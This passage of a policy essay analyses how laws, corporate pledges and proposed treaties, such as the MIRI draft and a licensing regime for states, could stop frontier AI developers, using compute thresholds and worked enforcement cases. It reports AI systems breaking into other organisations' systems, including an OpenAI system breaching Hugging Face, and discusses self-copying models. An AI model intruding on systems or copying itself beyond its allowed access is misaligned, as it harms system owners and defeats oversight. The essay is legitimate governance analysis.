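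The Convention provides for no fines or inspectors. Parties must set up national oversight bodies and report to a conference of all the parties. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. Nobody had ratified it by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would oppose global efforts to control AI, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

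### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pause

Companies have pledged more than any of these laws require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. No statute covers everything trained by these companies, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

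Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point. This promise covers development, which Article 5 of the AI Act does not. But each company decides for itself what is intolerable, and the commitments name no one to check its decision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025.

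Anthropic had earlier made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk and expects to delay development mainly if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

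Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to make this change, and no customer or government could have sued to prevent it. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping such a promise, because the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it explains why. The EU also loosened its rules in 2026, but the Commission had to propose the change publicly in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states argued over it for months.

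Kaplan's reason is also the best argument for a treaty. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to competitors that continue, and the dangerous system may be built anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since urged all developers to slow down.

### The White House accord

The most prominent American pledge is the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

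- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the response.

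Not long before the accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Even so, the accord calls only for companies to have controls that prevent hacking, and does not forbid anyone to train or release a model that hacks.

The accord had no deadlines until early December 2026, when a White House task force agreed some with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse points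 out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Critics have objected that it has no penalties and that the companies control the process. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked what other trillion-dollar industry "marks its own homework". Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but said it lacked independence because the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor, *Human Resources Director* reported.

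Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, found a more specific gap in the accord, which does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that an auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to examine only the areas where the company expects to do well. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. It would matter even more in a treaty, because other governments would have to rely on the audit.

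Supporters say pledges can do some good while legislators are still arguing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the accord as better than an international agreement that he does not expect to be reached. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open.

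Pledges can take effect faster than laws. The six companies are due to have auditors three months after signing the accord. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before the AI Office could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. A pledge can also draw on companies' knowledge of their own systems, which legislators often lack.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it would not release its latest model, because its testing had found safety risks. But according to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its systems broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Self-regulation depends on who prevails in a company's internal disagreements at the time. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI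 self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The US government has so far avoided taking such powers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models before release, but officials cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). If the United States owed other countries due diligence over its developers, the accord would be weak evidence of such diligence, because the accord creates no rules to enforce.

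### Paris and Dumfries House

Unusually, governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 together. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Besides promising to be able to shut down their models, developers agreed to disclose the models' capabilities and known risks. They will also support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to refuse. Governments promised whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns without retaliation. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

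The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the *Global Call*, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It is not entirely clear which companies did, since Stanciuc counted ten, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, while the Dutch government lists nine, without Sakana. A treaty, by contrast, has an official depositary that keeps a list of parties, which a court could consult.

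In early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten more principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III had called at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports that the developers agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

A pledge can have some legal force even if those who made it did not intend this. A company that tells customers it has an independent auditor when it has none may be deceiving them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Investors can also sue over false statements, and Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock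 market listing. But while these laws punish a company for misleading people, they do not prevent it from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did.

### Ordinary law

Even without an AI statute, a prosecutor or a victim may already have a case against a developer. If a model copies itself onto someone else's computer without permission, hacking laws might apply. But these laws usually require that a person intended the intrusion, and an AI system may break in without its developer's knowledge.

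A class action against OpenAI may test this. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law and that OpenAI cannot use the system's autonomy as an excuse. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to prevent such intrusions. But liability would still be a remedy after the harm, and it would not apply to a system that copies itself only onto computers its owner has rented, though a red line might well forbid such copying.

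### Talks between governments

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss it. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI. It ends with a summary by its chairs, so it cannot bind states or companies. Almost every government can take part, including those that host no large developer and were not invited to Paris. The Dialogue could help states agree on a red line by building consensus on what is dangerous, much as early meetings on chemical weapons did.

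Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. After the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international standards for AI to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

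The G20 cannot make law, and it usually works by consensus, so the Compact would probably be another political declaration. Its advantage is that an agreement on even one prohibition would include the governments of most frontier developers. Those governments would then have to bind their companies at home. Britain hosts Google DeepMind but has no statute on frontier AI, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. If other governments also wait, none of them will have a law ready when the principles are agreed.

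### Who is left out

The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to small companies as well as large ones, but most of the other laws have thresholds. A developer that trains a model with less than 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53, however dangerous the model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold that isn't lowered will exempt increasingly capable models each year.

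Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computation. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company with so little revenue could train a model above California's computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework. It would have to report incidents, but the Act provides no fine for such a company if it fails to. Legislators chose the revenue test to spare start-ups from paperwork, which is reasonable for reporting duties. A prohibition should apply regardless of revenue, because it places little burden on a small company that has no plans to build what is prohibited.

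These laws mostly do not cover individuals either. The AI Act does not impose a user's duties on someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes, so police who find a person running a forbidden system at home would have to rely on national criminal law. The American statutes do not mention users.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety requirements for the largest models, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Most countries have no comparable law. A developer in the United Arab Emirates that sells only to customers in the Gulf has no duties under European, American or Chinese AI rules. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Seoul commitments, but a new company in the country would not be bound even by those.

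## Proposed AI treaties: how they would reach developers

No treaty in force obliges a government to prohibit any general-purpose AI model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked at eight jurisdictions that had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention and found that doing so had given none of them a duty directed at such models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would create such duties. All the drafts rely on governments to control the companies, but they differ over how much discretion a government keeps and what other countries may do if it fails to do so.

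### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed text is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft treaty is therefore meant to stop companies well before they can build it.

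Under Article I, each party must "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". The Biological Weapons Convention uses almost the same verbs and leaves the rest to each government, but this draft adds numbers:

- Above 10^24 operations, a party must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the party must report the training run beforehand to a new International Superintelligence Agency, with the code and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can give itself more time and can pause a run that worries it.
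- Below 10^22, nobody needs permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of an existing model. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about three times the upper limit, so the treaty would stop developers from training new models on the scale of today's leading ones.

The draft also avoids the difficulty of proving intention, which hampered prosecutors when Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by post. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

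To make the limits enforceable, parties would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that the agency monitors. The owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. By the annotators' calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At that speed, they would pass the limit on further training in about ten weeks, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could break that rule.

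Article IX requires each party to "create or empower a domestic agency" and to pass the laws it needs to impose deterrent penalties. But these penalties are for people who do prohibited research, which includes work on making AI more capable or cheaper to train. If a company trains too large a model, the state must stop it, but the draft lets the state choose the punishment. A government could therefore set a maximum fine as small as New York's and claim to have complied.

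### What happens to a state that fails

A party that suspects another of a violation would notify it and receive an explanation within five days. If the agency's 15-member council then found a violation, by majority vote if necessary, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber attacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

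The draft allows such action, as a last resort, against "a State or other actor" inside or outside the treaty, even if the host government has done nothing wrong. If a state licensed its developers carefully but missed one secret project, another country could bomb a data centre on its territory. The strict liability rule for falling satellites also applies to careful governments, but it only requires them to pay compensation.

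The legal basis for these strikes is weak. The annotators rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most governments reject the use of force against a threat that is not imminent. States might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but they cannot consent for a state that never joined. The annotators reply that countries already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that explicit rules make abuse less likely. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since the draft requires the attacker to explain itself publicly and stop once the danger has passed. But explicit rules allowing strikes would also make governments much more reluctant to sign.

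MIRI's governance researchers later rewrote the treaty as a deal between the United States and China that other countries could join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text, which keeps the same limits but changes who decides. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve a training run between the two limits. A council, initially made up of the two countries, would act by unanimous consensus.

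The veto makes the agreement easier for both governments to accept, but the council apparently could not find either country in violation, or approve a surprise inspection of its data centres, without that country's vote. The other country would have to rely on its own intelligence services and the threat to withdraw or use force.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade instead of force. States would create an International AI Organization to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". To be certified, a state would have to adopt minimum standards in law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Assessors would probably look at results as well as statutes, as the Financial Action Task Force does.

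The standards could require each state to run three kinds of licensing:

- A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and would have to submit its plans and an assessment of the risks.
- A company that trains models above a certain size would need a licence for itself, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence, could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. Violations would bring "penalties and potential loss of license".

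Member states would refuse to import "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from a state without a certificate, and could stop selling it chips. There is a precedent in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and can keep airlines out of the United States if their government fails. Even a well-run airline can be shut out this way, so it has a good reason to lobby for a better regulator.

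In the strictest version, a state would have to write these trade bans into its own law to get certified. When a country breaks an agreement, somebody usually has to organise the punishment, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this arrangement, punishment would be automatic unless governments organised to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if one of the largest markets left.

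Customs officers would have more trouble with AI than the FAA has with airlines, because the FAA can see whose aircraft has landed, but customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods. The ban would work best against companies that sell access to their models online, since a government can order banks and cloud providers not to deal with them.

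The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence. Trager and colleagues argue that most frontier development is private and that military agreements will take longer. But the exclusion creates the same loophole for defence contractors as Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor does.

### Safety institutes with the power to stop training

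*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit behind the proposal, includes loss of control among those risks in its post *new ai safety treaty paper out*.

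A decision by a network of national AI safety institutes would bind a private company only if national law made it binding, so each state would have to give someone the legal power to halt a company's work. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-known institutes, tests models with companies' cooperation and cannot order them to stop. China was not a member of the existing network when governments launched it in November 2024.

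An institute would also need convincing evidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has said its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous biology is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Luca Righetti, a researcher they cite, suggests designing tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

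The choice between these approaches affects when a state breaks the treaty. A government that allows training to continue after ambiguous test results has complied if the institute has to prove danger, but has failed to enforce the rule if the developer has to prove safety. Because the tests are poor, most results will be ambiguous, so the burden of proof could matter more than the computing threshold.

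### An AI agency, or a longer Resolution 1540

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States would still regulate AI, while the agency would coordinate their work and help enforce red lines. Chesterman admitted that the comparison with nuclear energy was imperfect. Nuclear weapons programmes need particular materials and are expensive and hard to hide, whereas dangerous AI may be inexpensive and easy to hide.

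The agency would also have the IAEA's problem with enforcement. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA can only refer violations to the Security Council, which may not act. If the AI agency did the same, the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves.

Governments could also extend Resolution 1540 to some AI models without a new agency or a Security Council vote. The "related materials" that states must guard and control already include technology on the supplier groups' lists. If the Australia Group listed the weights of models that can design pathogens, every state would arguably have to protect those weights and control their export, as it must with certain laboratory equipment. The exemptions for public information would be an obstacle if the developer had already published the model.

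The Council would need a new resolution to cover a self-copying system unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. A state that ignored either version would face no automatic penalty.

### Regulators who protect their own companies

All these plans need regulators who will say no to powerful companies. In aviation, which Trager and colleagues use as a model, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. An AI regulator would face even more pressure if its government thought that a delay would let a rival country take the lead.

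MIRI's annotated draft treaty would have international inspectors monitor data centres, and a state would have to admit a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers could report directly to the treaty's agency, and other countries would have to offer them asylum. Trager and colleagues would have an outside organisation assess regulators instead of companies. If a state could not afford a good regulator, the organisation would monitor companies there on request, but the state would still have to impose any penalties.

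They keep foreign inspectors away from the most advanced companies because inspectors could leak technical secrets. A company's own government is the safest to trust with those secrets, but it also has the strongest reason to be lenient. The IAEA has a similar problem with intelligence reports, which it shows to a few staff who sign confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues expect such methods to help with AI but not solve the problem, partly because the safety standards may depend on secret knowledge of how the best models work.

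Companies would also press for the rules to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a treaty might relax a limit on computing power once AI was safer. He expects companies with money at stake to try to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not that served its purpose. If the limit instead expired on a fixed date, they could spend the years before then preparing to rush ahead once it ended.

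### Companies and countries outside the treaty

A developer that dislikes the treaty could move to a country that has not joined. MIRI replies that the developer would have trouble getting chips there, because under the annotated draft, parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Trager and colleagues add that the developer would lose customers, since members would not buy what it produced. Both measures would work well if the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined and Taiwan followed the rules, but badly if one important supplier stayed out.

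Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up. They expect that the two powers could bring in nearly all other countries through trade, security guarantees and, where necessary, sanctions. Many governments would have no existing rules to build on. South Africa had no rules on general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

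A member could also leave. MIRI's later version requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties could try to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up, members would need to be no longer bound by the time it was ready. The shorter notice period makes the treaty easier to join, but it would also let a government under pressure from its own companies leave quickly.

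### Cheaper training

Finke observes that a computing limit would not stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now, 16 H100s could train in three months a model as capable as one that would take them two years to train today.

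Nobody has found a limit that is clearly right even for the present. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds for oversight ranging from 10^21 operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI), a 10,000-fold difference. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to revise the figure, and other researchers think it may need revising every couple of months. Under the annotated draft, the agency's director-general could change it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would be much faster than reaching consensus under Wassenaar or passing a new act of parliament. But national laws would have to refer to the agency's current figure, and some constitutions might not let a foreign official change the definition of a crime.

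MIRI's other reply is to ban the research that makes training cheaper. The annotated draft would forbid parties from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. It suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where former AI researchers work. It estimates that about 5,000 people work on the technical staff of the leading companies and that some 70,000 attend the main conferences. Such a ban would intrude far more on private life than a limit on data centres. In the United States, it would also face the same free-speech objections as the controls on encryption.

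The ban may also have come too late to work as planned. The annotators wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what existing models were working on as well as what people were doing, which the annotators admit is much harder than detecting a new training run.

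### Finding governments willing to sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would forgo useful technology, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets. Despite the Trump administration's opposition to global control of AI, the United States and China can agree on general statements. Both endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

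MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly find it, and that a crisis or public pressure could change their minds. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country begins tracking its own chips. The two governments would then warn each other of large training runs, test ways of checking compliance and finally negotiate limits. This sequence is more plausible than immediate acceptance of the full treaty, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Chip tracking would be especially useful, because a country cannot enforce any computing limit without knowing where its chips are.

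The strongest members might have little to fear from violating a treaty they had signed. Finke assumes that great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A trade ban could ruin a small country's AI industry, but few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China.

### A worked example: no large training run without permission

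A treaty could require each party to prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from training a model with more than 10^24 operations without the party's authorisation. Only the new training would count, so a person who alters a finished model would not be held responsible for the computing its maker used. At the speed the annotated draft assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in twelve days. Renting them at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, roughly the 2025 price, would cost less than $1 million.

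| Developer | Law needed | Point of control | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | A licence for each large run, a power to halt it and fines based on turnover | Its data centres and staff | The government approves whatever the company requests |
| Publisher of open weights | The same licence, with conditions on publication | The decision to publish | Other people modify a model that the state authorised |
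| Small group renting computing power | A criminal offence for the group and a duty on providers to check for a licence | The provider's records of customers and chip use | The group splits the work or rents chips in a non-party state |
| Individual modifying a model | A separate offence covering dangerous altered models | Hosting sites and seized computers | The modification uses too little computing to count |

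If a frontier developer secretly trained a model above the limit, its state would breach an obligation of result even if the regulator had been careful. The state would breach an obligation of conduct only if it had been negligent, for example by employing no inspectors or ignoring a whistleblower. Other governments would struggle to prove negligence from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares controls built into chips, notes that a treaty's inspectors and a national regulator have very different needs. A regulator can demand a company's records and punish it for lying, while foreign inspectors need evidence that neither the company nor its government could have faked.

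A larger flaw in the clause is that each state authorises its own developers, so a government could approve every application the day it arrived. It would still meet an obligation of result, because no unauthorised training would occur, and it could meet an obligation of conduct by diligently catching anyone who failed to apply. To prevent this, the treaty would need to set conditions for approval, such as passing an independent test, give the decision to an international body, as MIRI proposes, or have outsiders judge the regulator, as Trager and colleagues propose.

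The clause controls the training of models but not the publication of their weights. If France authorised Mistral to train a model and Mistral published the weights, France would have complied whatever people did with the copies, whether the clause imposed an obligation of result or one of conduct. France might still violate the general duty of due diligence if it knew that the model was dangerous. The treaty could close this gap by requiring states to include conditions on publication in each licence. If Mistral then published a model in violation of those conditions, France would breach an obligation of result, but it would breach an obligation of conduct only if it had failed to supervise the company properly.

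Neither version would affect models that are already public. The annotators counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the models with published weights, and hope only to prevent large modifications to them.

A small group with $1 million could exceed the training limit in a fortnight, so its compute provider is best placed to stop it. The provider would have to ask for a licence before starting any job of that size. The licensing threshold for data centres also has to match the training limit. The plan by Trager and colleagues sets that threshold at 1,000 chips, so a provider with 900 H100s would need no licence, yet a customer could reach 10^24 operations there in about 13 days. The threshold made more sense in 2023, when most chips were slower.

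Splitting a run among providers is harder, but it is now possible for smaller models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 6 per cent of the limit.

Suppose three people in Spain rent chips in Malaysia under a false company name and exceed the limit. Under an obligation of result, both countries could be in breach, since Spain has jurisdiction over the people and Malaysia over the chips. Under an obligation of conduct, Malaysia would have complied if it had made providers check their customers and had regularly inspected the providers. Spain would almost certainly have complied unless it had ignored a warning, because police would have difficulty detecting three people working on computers at home. The treaty should therefore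 place the heavier duty on the country that hosts the chips. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, only Spain would have a duty, and Spain could do little to fulfil it.

**Individuals.** One H100 would need about 32 years to reach the limit, and a home computer would need longer. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model therefore breaks no rule. The state has not breached either kind of obligation, even if the altered model later causes serious damage.

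Lowering the limit would not help much. The researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2 for less than $200 probably used under a hundredth of the computing that the annotated draft allows for modifying an existing model. A limit low enough to catch them would also catch students and hospitals adapting models for ordinary work. Counting the original training towards the limit would be worse, since every small change to a large model would become an unauthorised training run. States would then constantly breach an obligation of result, and under an obligation of conduct they would have to show reasonable efforts to stop a mostly harmless practice.

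To cover this person, the treaty would need a rule about what the altered model can do or what it is for, regardless of how much computing went into it. Britain's proposed offence for models optimised to make sexual images of children works this way. Under such a rule, a state would meet an obligation of conduct by creating the offence, acting on tips and ordering hosting sites to remove the files. But it would breach an obligation of result as soon as one person in its territory made such a model, probably without the government knowing.
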